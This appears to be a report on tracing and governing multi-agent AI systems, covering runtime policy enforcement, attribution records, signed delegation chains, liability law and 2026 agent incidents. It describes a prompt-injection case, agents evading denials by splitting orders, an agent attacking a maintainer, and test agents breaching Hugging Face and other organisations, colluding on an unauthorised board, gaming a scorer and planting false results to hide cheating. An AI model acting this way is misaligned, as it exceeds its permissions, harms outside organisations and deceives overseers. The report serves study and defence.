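Like SARC, the ordinary policy engine blocked every large unapproved order. SARC did better only on total spending, because Besanson gave only SARC a rule for slowing down. He acknowledges that the same rule would probably help the policy engine as much. The test therefore shows that a company should specify what happens when a running total crosses a limit, but it doesn't show that SARC is a better product.

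The zeros also assume perfect checks. When Besanson made the rules miss 10% of violations and enforcement fail 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders got through. Simple arithmetic predicts about the same:

26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9

The simulation thus confirms the calculation but can't show how often real checks fail. The reported delay of 21 milliseconds per step was assumed in the model, not measured.

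### Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry

The system with the most detailed published test is Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry (GAAT), the extension of OpenTelemetry that Pathak and Jain presented in April 2026. It uses the record of agents' activity to trigger enforcement while they are still working. Each event in the record has six parts:

e = (time, sender, receiver, operation, context, governance)

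The governance part labels the data and records its lineage (the path it has taken). It also marks whether the system has verified the event, as "true", "false" or "unknown".

An event passes through these steps:

1. The agent's software records an operation and signs the event.
2. A central message system checks the signature and looks for repeated or missing events.
3. Open Policy Agent compares the event with 25 rules. If several rules apply, the strictest answer wins, so adding a rule never weakens enforcement.
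4. An enforcement service responds at one of five levels: allow (0), alert (1), flag (2), redirect (3) or quarantine (4).

Repeated violations raise the level:

level = min(4, base + ⌊|H| / k⌋)

The base is the starting level for this kind of violation, |H| is the number of the agent's violations within a recent period, and k is the number of violations needed to go up one level. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If the base is 2 and k is 2, an agent with three recent violations goes to level 3, and one with four goes to level 4. In quarantine, the agent loses its tool credentials, its place in the message system and its network access.

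Pathak and Jain added a circuit breaker that immediately quarantines an agent after more than 3k violations in a quarter of the usual period. But 3k violations add three levels, so any violation with a base level of at least 1 has already reached level 4 by then. In practice, the breaker matters mainly because only a human operator can reset it.

The live test used five agents that processed European customers' orders. Pathak and Jain ran 5,000 synthetic operations in ten batches of 500 and put 25 deliberate violations in each batch. The violations involved personal data sent to the wrong jurisdiction, missing consent, bias above a threshold or unauthorised access. They also tested four other systems on the same violations.

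| System | Violations prevented | False alarms | Delay listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% | 15.2 s |
| Cedar, a language for access rules | 76.8% | 2.5% | 112 ms |
| Separate checks at each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% | 45 ms |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% | 340 ms |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% | 8.4 ms |

GAAT's advantage over the per-agent checks supports the case for sequence rules, since a check at one agent can't determine where data came from two steps earlier. But only GAAT had the lineage data. Pathak and Jain argue that this is fair because lineage is part of GAAT's design, and they acknowledge that they ran the per-agent checks with default settings. The test shows that lineage helps, but not that GAAT uses it better than another system would. With the same data, a gateway might have caught most of the violations it missed.

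Only 250 of the 5,000 operations were violations, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. GAAT missed about four of them. Its reported detection rate of 98.3% doesn't match a whole number of violations, since 98.3% of 250 is 245.75, and Pathak and Jain don't explain how they averaged the results. They also designed the violations themselves, so the test doesn't show how GAAT would perform against an attacker who knew its rules.

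The timing is a more serious problem. The paper counts a violation as prevented only if GAAT blocked it before the operation finished, but it measures delays from the end of a span, the record of one operation. GAAT took a median of 8.4 milliseconds from that point to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to act on it. If the span covers the operation itself, the operation was already over, and a €6,200 debit, for example, would already have gone through. GAAT may have stopped a later step, such as forwarding the data to another agent, but the paper doesn't say so.

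The dashboard's result raises the same doubt. The dashboard had no automatic enforcement and took 15.2 seconds to detect a violation, yet the paper credits it with preventing 27.1% of violations. The delays in the table aren't comparable, because GAAT's 8.4 milliseconds covers only detection, while the gateway's 340 milliseconds includes enforcement. The fair comparison is between the gateway's 340 milliseconds and GAAT's 127 milliseconds, which also includes enforcement. Even that comparison is biased towards GAAT if the gateway acts before an operation and GAAT acts afterwards.

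A second test used 12,000 traces from 48 hours of operation, without deliberate violations. Pathak and Jain report that GAAT prevented 99.7% of violations and that about 37 escaped. But 37 is 0.3% of 12,000, so they seem to have divided by the number of traces instead of the number of violations. The paper doesn't give the number of violations, but if 5% of the traces had contained one, as in the first test, there would have been 600, and GAAT would have prevented about 94% of them. In about 15 of the 37 cases, enforcement arrived within two milliseconds of the operation's completion.

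Quarantining the wrong agent would also be costly. Pathak and Jain calculate that this should happen in at most 3.08% of cases, from a noise rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0308

The limit held in only 84.38% of the simulations because errors often came in groups, and the formula assumes they don't. A corrected formula held in 96.1%. A company that quarantines purchasing agents automatically should therefore expect some false quarantines and have another way to place urgent orders.

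### When a check can't give an answer

A decision point may be offline, or an event may have an invalid signature. A system that fails closed blocks the action in such cases, and one that fails open lets it continue. GAAT fails closed for high-risk operations, which made up 18% of the total. It redirects medium-risk ones and only raises an alert for low-risk ones. Pathak and Jain measured what this choice cost under attack:

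| Attack on the telemetry | Mode | Attacks that got through | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged events | Closed | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Forged events | Open | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Replayed events | Closed | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Missing events | Closed | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Missing events | Open | 7.7% | 0.0% |

Failing closed greatly reduced successful forgeries but denied some legitimate work. For missing events, it had the greatest drawbacks and no measured benefit. GAAT failed to notice 7.7% of the gaps, but this figure doesn't measure whether the unrecorded actions went ahead.

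GAAT detects missing events with a statistical model that learned the normal order of events from 8,000 traces. It raises an alert when the events it receives become too unlikely under that model. This caught 92.3% of omissions, compared with 71% for an earlier method that only counted events. Most of the missed omissions involved retries that weren't in the training traces.

The same choice arises when a person doesn't answer. Besanson requires every request for approval to have a time limit based on how long the company can still undo the action. If nobody answers in time, the system denies the request. He uses queueing theory to estimate how long people will take. With one approver who can handle μ requests an hour, and requests arriving at random at an average of λ an hour, the average wait is:

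W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

If Alice can handle 12 requests an hour and receives 6, each waits five minutes on average. If she receives 11, the average wait rises to 55 minutes. A supplier who holds a price for half an hour would often withdraw the offer before she saw it. The manufacturer would then need more approvers or a rule that sends Alice fewer requests.

For Alice's order, the payment check should fail closed, because a late order usually does less harm than a wrong payment. The check on reading the stock database can fail open if the data isn't sensitive. The choice is less obvious when a missing part would stop the production line, so the manufacturer should decide in advance.

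An agent that is denied may try another way. Zhou and Zhang note that ordinary software repeats a failed request with the same identifier, so the receiving service can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead split the order, change the details or use another tool, and the service would treat this as a new request. The enforcement point therefore has to link the new attempt to Alice's original order.

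Stopping the agent also doesn't cancel a payment it has already submitted. Similarly, GAAT's quarantine lets the manufacturer cut off its own sub-agent but not the supplier's agent, which can still collect a payment the sub-agent approved.

### Other measured systems

Other systems published in 2025 and 2026 report high success rates, but they measure different things. Bensalem and colleagues summarise four of them:

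| System | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Applies written rules when certain events occur | Prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by programming agents, and all hazardous actions in tests of embodied agents |
| ShieldAgent | Extracts checkable rules from policy documents | Recalled 90.1% of the rules |
| Agent-C | Uses a logic solver to keep the agent's output within rules about the order of actions | Perfect compliance on retail and airline tasks |
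| VeriGuard | Verifies a policy beforehand and monitors the agent as it runs | Almost no successful attacks |

These results can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. ShieldAgent's figure measures how well it finds the right rules, which is only the first step towards blocking an action. Agent-C's perfect score means that the agent never broke an encoded rule, but Agent-C wouldn't enforce a limit that Alice mentioned and nobody encoded.

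VeriGuard comes closest to what the manufacturer needs, because it kept attacks out without greatly reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. A prevention rate means little without a figure for how much legitimate work still gets done, since a system that blocked every order would also prevent every overpayment. GAAT's false-alarm rate of 0.9% partly measures this. In a company whose agents make 10,000 legitimate calls a day, that rate would mean about 90 wrong interventions a day, and someone would have to deal with each one that blocked an order.

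## How an action is traced to the person who authorised it

Some bad purchases will pass every check, because a check can only apply the rules somebody wrote. Suppose a supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to order marine bearings instead of standard ones. The sub-agent follows it and buys 400 for €4,900. Its credentials are valid, the price is within Alice's limit, and the delegation chain leads back to her. The factory can't use the bearings, and the finance department asks who ordered them.

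### Execution, authority, cause and responsibility

That question has four possible meanings. The finance department may want to know which agent instance executed the purchase, whose authority it carried, what caused it, or who should answer for it. If Alice had bought the wrong bearings herself, her name would probably answer all four. Here the answers differ:

| Question | Answer for the marine bearings | Main evidence |
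|---|---|---|
| Which instance executed the purchase? | The sub-agent | Its workload identity and session record |
| Whose authority did it carry? | Alice's | The delegation token |
| What caused it? | Hidden text on the supplier's page | A saved copy of the page and a record of the agent's choice |
| Who should answer for it? | Possibly the supplier, the manufacturer or both | Contracts, the law, and who could have prevented it |

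The evidence about execution and authority is accurate, but on its own it would lead an investigator to blame Alice or her agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a delegation graph, which shows who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which shows where content came from and where it could flow. Nobody gave the supplier's page authority, so it appears only in the provenance graph, as something the sub-agent read before placing the order.

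Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem and want the two graphs evaluated together whenever an agent calls a tool. The order system would check both that the sub-agent is allowed to buy bearings and that the content that led to the purchase is allowed to trigger one.

It is hard to establish which content changed the sub-agent's choice. Before ordering, it may have read the page, three quotations and Alice's message. A record that it read the page doesn't prove that the page changed its choice. An investigator could run the same agent again with and without the hidden text. If it chose marine bearings in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in one of 20 without it, the text would be the likely cause. A single run of each kind would be weak evidence because agents can respond differently to the same input. The test requires the original page, the same model version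 and the agent's earlier context, which few companies keep for routine purchases.

### Attribution Completeness and Attribution Chain Depth

*Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, proposes two measures of how well records preserve the chain of responsibility. For each relevant action i, let ρᵢ be the true chain, which starts with whoever executed the action and ends with the person or organisation that began the task. Let ρ̂ᵢ be the part an investigator can recover from the records, starting at the executor and stopping at the first gap. With n relevant actions, and vertical bars for the length of a chain or the size of a set:

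Attribution Completeness (AC) = |{i : |ρ̂ᵢ| = |ρᵢ|}| / n

Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) = (|ρ̂₁| + |ρ̂₂| + … + |ρ̂ₙ|) / n

AC is the share of actions with a fully recovered chain, and ACD is the average length recovered. Here is an invented version of Alice's order with ten actions:

| Actions | Number | True length of each chain | Length recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the stock database and starts the sub-agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
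| The sub-agent reads the supplier list and requests three quotations | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The sub-agent accepts an offer and adds express freight | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The supplier's agent requests payment | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The payment service debits the account | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Six of the ten chains are complete:

AC = 6 / 10 = 0.6

ACD = (2×2 + 4×3 + 2×1 + 1 + 2) / 10 = 2.1

With perfect records, ACD would be 3.1. The rule about gaps makes both measures strict. If the payment service recorded its own name and Alice's but none of the agents between them, the recovered length would be only one, even though an investigator would still know where the chain ended.

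AC can also overstate traceability because it gives every action the same weight. In the example, the four incomplete chains belong to the four actions that committed or moved money. If the assistant made another 90 well-recorded stock checks, AC would rise to 96%, but the payment would be no easier to trace. A company should therefore calculate AC separately for payments and other consequential actions. An assistant that works alone can have perfect records and an ACD of only two, so ACD means little without the true chain lengths. *Auditable Agents* therefore uses AC as a requirement and ACD only for diagnosis. Both measures require knowing the true chain, which is possible in a test but often not in an investigation.

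The paper reports no AC or ACD values for any system, and its experiments provide indirect evidence. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. The scan suggests that such projects are poorly prepared for audits, but it didn't measure how many actions an investigator could trace.

In another experiment, a firewall called Aegis checked agents' tool calls before they ran. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its signed records identified the agent and session behind each call, but included only part of the delegation chain. Adding a recorder therefore adds little delay, but the recorder still needs a source for the full chain.

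The most unusual experiment tests whether text can be traced to an agent when logs are missing. Software slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With groups of four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. On a separate measure of agent-level attribution, with all identifiers removed, it scored 21.5% to 24.5%. Other methods scored at most 4.2%, but even the higher score is far too low to justify blaming anyone. A perfect result would still identify only which agent wrote the text, not who authorised it. All three experiments rely on the researchers' own tools, and none traces a real incident from the action to the responsible person.

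In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, only 28% of organisations reported that they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits from evidence that few organisations can do this. The figure also reflects what respondents believed about their systems, which may overstate how often a trace would succeed. A sponsor may be just the employee responsible for an agent, whereas attributing Alice's order requires knowing who authorised that purchase.

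### The attribution record in SARC

Besanson proposes attaching the whole chain to every entry in an agent's trace. His record has six fields, shown here for the purchase of the marine bearings:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Call chain | Alice, purchasing assistant, sub-agent |
| Planner, which chose the action | Sub-agent |
| Executor, which called the tool | Sub-agent |
| Tool | The supplier's ordering interface |
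| Authority at that moment | Up to 400 bearings for at most €5,000 |
| Rules checked, with results | Total within limit: passed. Supplier approved: passed |

Recording the planner and the executor separately helps when one agent makes a decision and another carries it out. If the assistant had chosen the marine bearings and told the sub-agent to order them, a log of tool calls would identify only the sub-agent. Nested OAuth tokens identify earlier agents but not their limits, which the authority field records.

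Long chains create a problem that Besanson calls attribution dilution. Every action has a record, but after several handoffs nobody can easily see how the action relates to the original request. He therefore stores the trace as a tree in which each agent's records are attached to the delegation that started its work. The assistant must keep the sub-agent's full records rather than replace them with a summary such as "the agent ordered bearings", which would hide whether the sub-agent followed an instruction or made its own choice. He leaves one attack unsolved, in which an attacker who can influence when one agent calls another lengthens the chain to make it harder to follow.

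In Besanson's simulation of purchase orders, an automatic checker examined the traces from all 50 runs and found that every action had a call chain. It checked only that the chain wasn't empty, not whether it was correct. The six fields also contain no signature, so a supplier would have to trust whoever wrote them. They have no place to record the content that prompted the action either, so in the example, every entry could be accurate without showing that the supplier's page had changed the order.

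### Signing outputs and delegations

In August 2026, Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, addressed two narrower questions: which company released a particular message, and whether the company before it in the chain had approved the handoff. Their method puts the signing key with the deployer, out of the agent's reach. If the sub-agent sends an order to the supplier, it works as follows:

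1. The sub-agent produces the order.
2. The software that runs the sub-agent for the manufacturer calculates a fingerprint of the exact message.
3. That software signs a record containing the fingerprint, the agent instance, the deployer, the previous record in the chain, the position in the chain, an expiry time and a number that it uses only once.
4. The supplier recalculates the fingerprint from the message it received and checks the signature against its list of approved deployers.

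If anyone alters the order, the fingerprints won't match, so the supplier can't later produce a changed version and claim that the manufacturer signed it.

Liu and Yu compare three ways to link such records into an ancestry, the path of delegations that led to a message. A signed linked list is a hash chain in which the company that receives a task signs the new record. A Merkle-chain version replaces the previous record's hash with a Merkle root for the whole path so far. In a co-signed graph, both companies must sign any delegation between them.

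The difference matters if an attacker steals a key. An attacker with the supplier's key might want to make it look as if the manufacturer delegated a task it never approved. With a linked list, the attacker can copy the fingerprint of a genuine manufacturer record into a new record and sign it with the supplier's key. The co-signed graph also requires the manufacturer's signature, which the attacker can't produce.

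| Test | Linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen supplier key, invented delegation from the manufacturer | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Stolen supplier key, rewritten records inside the supplier | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both companies' keys stolen, invented delegation between them | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Average time to check an ancestry of depth five | 0.02 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.50 ms |

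The researchers also ran 27,000 altered chains through their software, which accepted none. They present this as a test of the implementation, because the security depends on the signatures and hash functions.

In a more realistic test, a parent agent found another agent through A2A. The second agent called an MCP tool and wrote an answer with a language model. Thirty tasks took an average of 771 milliseconds without evidence, 826 with the linked list and 813 with the co-signed graph. The co-signed graph requires more work than the linked list, so its faster result probably reflects variation in the model's speed. Issuing and checking its evidence took about 28 milliseconds in total. On three rented servers in separate data-centre zones, all 1,000 valid paths passed, and the evidence took an average of 3.7 milliseconds to issue and 5.0 to verify. These figures exclude encrypted connections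 and a separate key-management service, both of which a company would normally use.

The main drawback of co-signing is that the manufacturer's signing service has to be online whenever one of its agents delegates to another company. If the service rejects the request or doesn't reply, the delegation fails. Liu and Yu recommend the simpler linked list for delegation within one company. In Alice's case, that would mean a linked list for the handoff to the sub-agent and co-signing for the handoff to the supplier.

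A valid signature shows that the deployer's software released the message. It can't show that the message was harmless or that the agent understood its task, and the order for marine bearings would still have a valid signature. The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the deployer's software. If the manufacturer altered that software, it could sign messages no agent had produced. The required fields identify companies and agent instances, so the supplier would still need the manufacturer to connect the order to Alice.

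### Harm with several causes

The hidden instruction may only partly explain the purchase of the marine bearings. Perhaps the sub-agent was also allowed to place orders without anyone confirming the part number, and the purchase required both. *Auditable Agents* suggests that in such cases investigators should recover a network of influences instead of a single chain, linking components wherever one's output affected another's action. They would then have to decide how much each influence mattered.

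Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a measure for this. A party's causal contribution, κ, is the difference it made to the probability of harm:

κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's contribution is removed)

Suppose the chance of a wrong purchase was 0.90 as things stood. Without the supplier's hidden text it would have been 0.05, and with a check on part numbers at the manufacturer it would have been 0.10:

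κ(supplier) = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

κ(manufacturer) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

These add up to 1.65, so they can't be used directly as shares of responsibility. Hu and colleagues make responsibility proportional to κ, but only for parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They judge foreseeability by what an informed party in the same role should have expected, so that nobody benefits from keeping poor records. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or compensation schemes.

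Their conditions don't determine how large that remainder is. If both parties could have foreseen the harm, the conditions allow the supplier to bear 52% and the manufacturer 48%, with no remainder, but they also allow shares of 42.5% and 40%, with 17.5% for institutions. The formula also fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two hijacked agents both send the payment service the same false bank account. Removing either message leaves the harm just as likely, so κ is zero for both, and neither agent's operator would bear any responsibility.

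Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe κ directly. In their experiments on four sets of tasks, software predicted from an agent's early steps whether it was likely to fail, and did so much better than chance. But explaining a failure is harder than predicting one. In one example, the software flagged a badly chosen search query, and the researchers held the developer of the search skill responsible for not setting limits on it, although the software had not measured that developer's contribution. Such estimates could help an investigator decide where to look, but they are too uncertain to determine how much each party should pay.

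### Owners who have left and agents with several users

A scheduled agent can keep running after its owner loses the authority to approve its actions. For example, Alice approved a monthly order in March and changed departments in June. The records of the July purchase still lead back to her without a gap, so AC counts it as fully attributed. AC measures only whether the chain is complete, not whether the person it leads to still has authority.

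Besanson's record would show the problem if the system recalculated authority for every order, because the authority field lists only the permissions that everyone in the call chain holds at that moment. Once the company removes Alice's permissions, the agents have none left, and his design stops the task. This protects the company's money but may also stop the supply of bearings until her successor renews the order.

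Actions by shared agents are harder to trace because more than one person may have authorised them. A large purchase might need a request from Alice, approval from her manager and a budget release from finance. Besanson distinguishes between actions that need everyone's authority and those that any one qualified person can authorise. By default he requires everyone's, since an agent that proceeds with one approval may act on an incomplete chain of authority. The record of such a purchase therefore has to include all three people, so a single field for "the user" is not enough.

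One user can also affect another's order without authorising it. *Auditable Agents* cites research in which agents with shared memory applied information from one user's task to another's, without any attacker involved. For instance, a colleague of Alice's might tell the department's assistant to use express freight for an urgent job. If the assistant saved this as a general preference, it might add €880 to Alice's next order. That order would carry Alice's authority, but her colleague's instruction would have caused the extra cost. To trace the cost to that instruction, the company needs to record who contributed each item in the shared memory and for which task.

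### Agents with no identifiable operator

Some agents act in public though no company admits to running them. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh could see the agent's account and posts, but not who operated it. Someone later came forward anonymously as the operator.

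In this case the agent's account and posts were visible, so there was good public evidence of how the attack was carried out, but that evidence did not identify the operator. Even the operator's name would not have settled what caused the attack, because the operator might have ordered it, written general instructions that encouraged it, or known nothing about it until afterwards.

Better signatures don't identify an anonymous operator, who could create a key, sign every message and discard the key after an incident. Liu and Yu assume that someone controls which deployers may join the list of trusted keys, and exclude open systems in which an attacker can enrol without a check. Identity binding, in which an intermediary holds the operator's name, would be more useful than better signatures. A website could require it before an agent publishes anything or submits code. This requirement would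 exclude some harmless anonymous agents, and an operator could still avoid it by controlling the agent through an ordinary human account.

### What the law says about agents' actions

The law often holds a party responsible for an agent's action without establishing exactly what caused it. Rules differ between countries, and courts have decided few cases about agents like Alice's, so this section describes how existing rules would probably apply.

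Under the common law of agency, actual authority binds a principal to whatever the principal permitted an agent to do. Apparent authority also binds a principal whose own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. If the manufacturer had presented a human as its buyer, and that person agreed to pay €6,200 despite a private limit of €5,000, the supplier could still enforce the price.

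These rules don't apply directly to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, requires a legal agent to be a person and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The user therefore can't shift responsibility to the program. But a court would still have to decide how far ideas such as apparent authority apply to a program that negotiates.

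The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act requires the agent's action to be legally attributable to the party it would bind. The manufacturer therefore couldn't get out of the order simply because Alice never saw the final terms. It could still argue that an impostor placed the order, and identity and delegation records would then be important evidence.

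The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that countries may adopt, deals more directly with unexpected actions. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. An optional article prevents a party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. Under that article, a supplier that planted the instruction to buy marine bearings could not hold the manufacturer to the order. If an outsider had planted it without the supplier's knowledge, the manufacturer would probably have to pay and then try to recover the money from the outsider.

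Courts can also hold a company responsible for what its system tells the public. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case involved a chatbot and a small sum, but the same reasoning would make it difficult for the manufacturer to blame its purchasing agent.

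Claims against the developer are less certain. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, treat software as a product but cover only harm to individuals. The manufacturer therefore couldn't use them to recover the cost of useless bearings and would have to rely on its contract with the vendor. The proposed EU AI Liability Directive would have presumed fault in certain cases, but Hu and colleagues note that it might not have covered harm that arose only from an interaction between components. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

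### Liability firebreaks and named owners

Companies can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance who will pay. A user can't reasonably audit every agent far down a long chain, so *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes "liability firebreaks". These are points fixed by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, with no right to pass it on, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

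The natural place for a firebreak in Alice's order is the third hop. If the supplier's agent accepted liability there, the manufacturer could claim from the supplier for a failure by the supplier's agent, the payment service or anyone else the supplier used, without first proving which of them had failed. The supplier would also have a reason to choose its partners carefully, because it would pay for their mistakes.

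An agent has no money and can't be sued, so the promise would have value only if the supplier signed the contract and could pay, perhaps through insurance. A promise from an anonymous operator would be worthless. A firebreak at the third hop also wouldn't cover mistakes made earlier in the chain. If the manufacturer's own sub-agent misread the part number, the supplier would have no reason to accept the loss. And if most suppliers' agents preferred to stop and ask, the extra requests could cause consent fatigue.

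Many companies prefer to assign each agent a named human owner. This gives investigators someone to contact and discourages departments from leaving agents unattended. But the owner may have had no real control over the agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is in the chain mainly to absorb the blame. They add that people who rarely do routine work lose the experience they need to handle exceptions, yet remain accountable for them.

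The objection is strong in Alice's case. If her approval screen had shown only "400 bearings, €4,900", she could not have known that the part was wrong, and her name on the order would prove only that she had approved a price and a quantity. The administrator who let the sub-agent order parts without a check on the part number had more control over this failure than she did. It is fair to hold an owner responsible for an agent only if the owner has enough information to notice a problem, enough time and expertise to judge it, and the power to stop the agent. The EU AI Act will similarly require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

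There is good reason to attach names to decisions as well as to agents. Alice would answer for her instruction and its limit, the administrator for the sub-agent's permissions, and the current owner for keeping the agent in service. If each could blame the others, an outsider might have nobody to claim from. The manufacturer should therefore answer to outsiders for everything its agents do, and use the named decisions to work out internally what went wrong.

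## How organisations share agent records, and what the 2026 incidents showed

A company that attaches names to decisions can work out what went wrong only in the part of an event it recorded. Alice's order left records at three companies, and an investigator can at least use their contracts to find out whom to ask. If an agent breaks into a company that has never dealt with its operator, the victim may have a detailed log but no name to attach to it. The operator could supply the name but doesn't know that anything happened.

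*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the parties share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations have agreed on common rules. In open environments, agents operate on public infrastructure with no common authority. Alice's first two hops are singular, and a contract with the supplier could make the third federated. In three incidents that came to light in 2026, agents reached external organisations that had no such agreement with the agents' developer.

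### The breach at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

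The table combines the technical report that OpenAI published in August with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to a message board that agents have improvised. They advise that the test need not stop | On-call staff |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service. It takes the service offline and rebuilds it | Incident responders |
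| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach. It has told law enforcement but can't identify the model behind the agents | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows of the connection |
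| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and connect their investigations | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | The public |

Identification therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion and four from its disclosure. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reported in July that the two companies first discussed the breach around 20 July. OpenAI replied that the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

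Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have reconstructed the intrusion alone. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes about 17,600 recovered actions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of this evidence came from a machine at another provider that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion, then matched them to its own logs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the first disclosure "the victim's view" because only OpenAI could identify whose agents they were.

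The missing records also affected explanations of the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR read their messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. METR had better evidence of the agents' aims, although it relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and describes those tools as often unreliable.

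The transcripts had faults too, with about 7% containing false command results that agents had planted while learning how to hide their cheating. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that these were all easily noticed tests and that the investigators saw no successful edits to the original transcripts. OpenAI says no attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors read. The accounts are compatible if a log accurately stored a result that was already false when it arrived.

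Outsiders found evidence that OpenAI and Hugging Face had missed or not connected. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI's August report had described one part of that day's activity. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the rest after Wiedermann-Moeller raised it, more than three months after it happened.

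### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's evaluations

In June, an OpenAI agent opened files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

An ordinary web log could show that someone had requested the files, but not that the visitor was an OpenAI agent. Investigators would need OpenAI's records to establish that, and to find out why the agent opened the files and what it did with them. The delay in notifying the government is harder to excuse than the delay in detection, because by then OpenAI knew something that the government needed in order to investigate.

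Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Up to four months may have passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure, although the disclosure date doesn't show when each victim learned of its breach. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured. A victim's log would show only that somebody had got in, so the victim would need Anthropic's settings to find out which systems the models were meant to reach.

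Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed such cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's disclosure prompts others to search their own records.

### What the technical measures could have changed

Individual identities would have helped most inside OpenAI. Many of its test workloads shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, so OpenAI couldn't use that credential to tell one agent from another. Separate credentials would have made it easier to tell which run wrote which message, and to cut off a single run. They might not have stopped the agents from communicating, because agents set up a new message board on 8 July, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July.

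The agents on the board also chose their own names. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. A verified instance ID on each message would have prevented that mistake.

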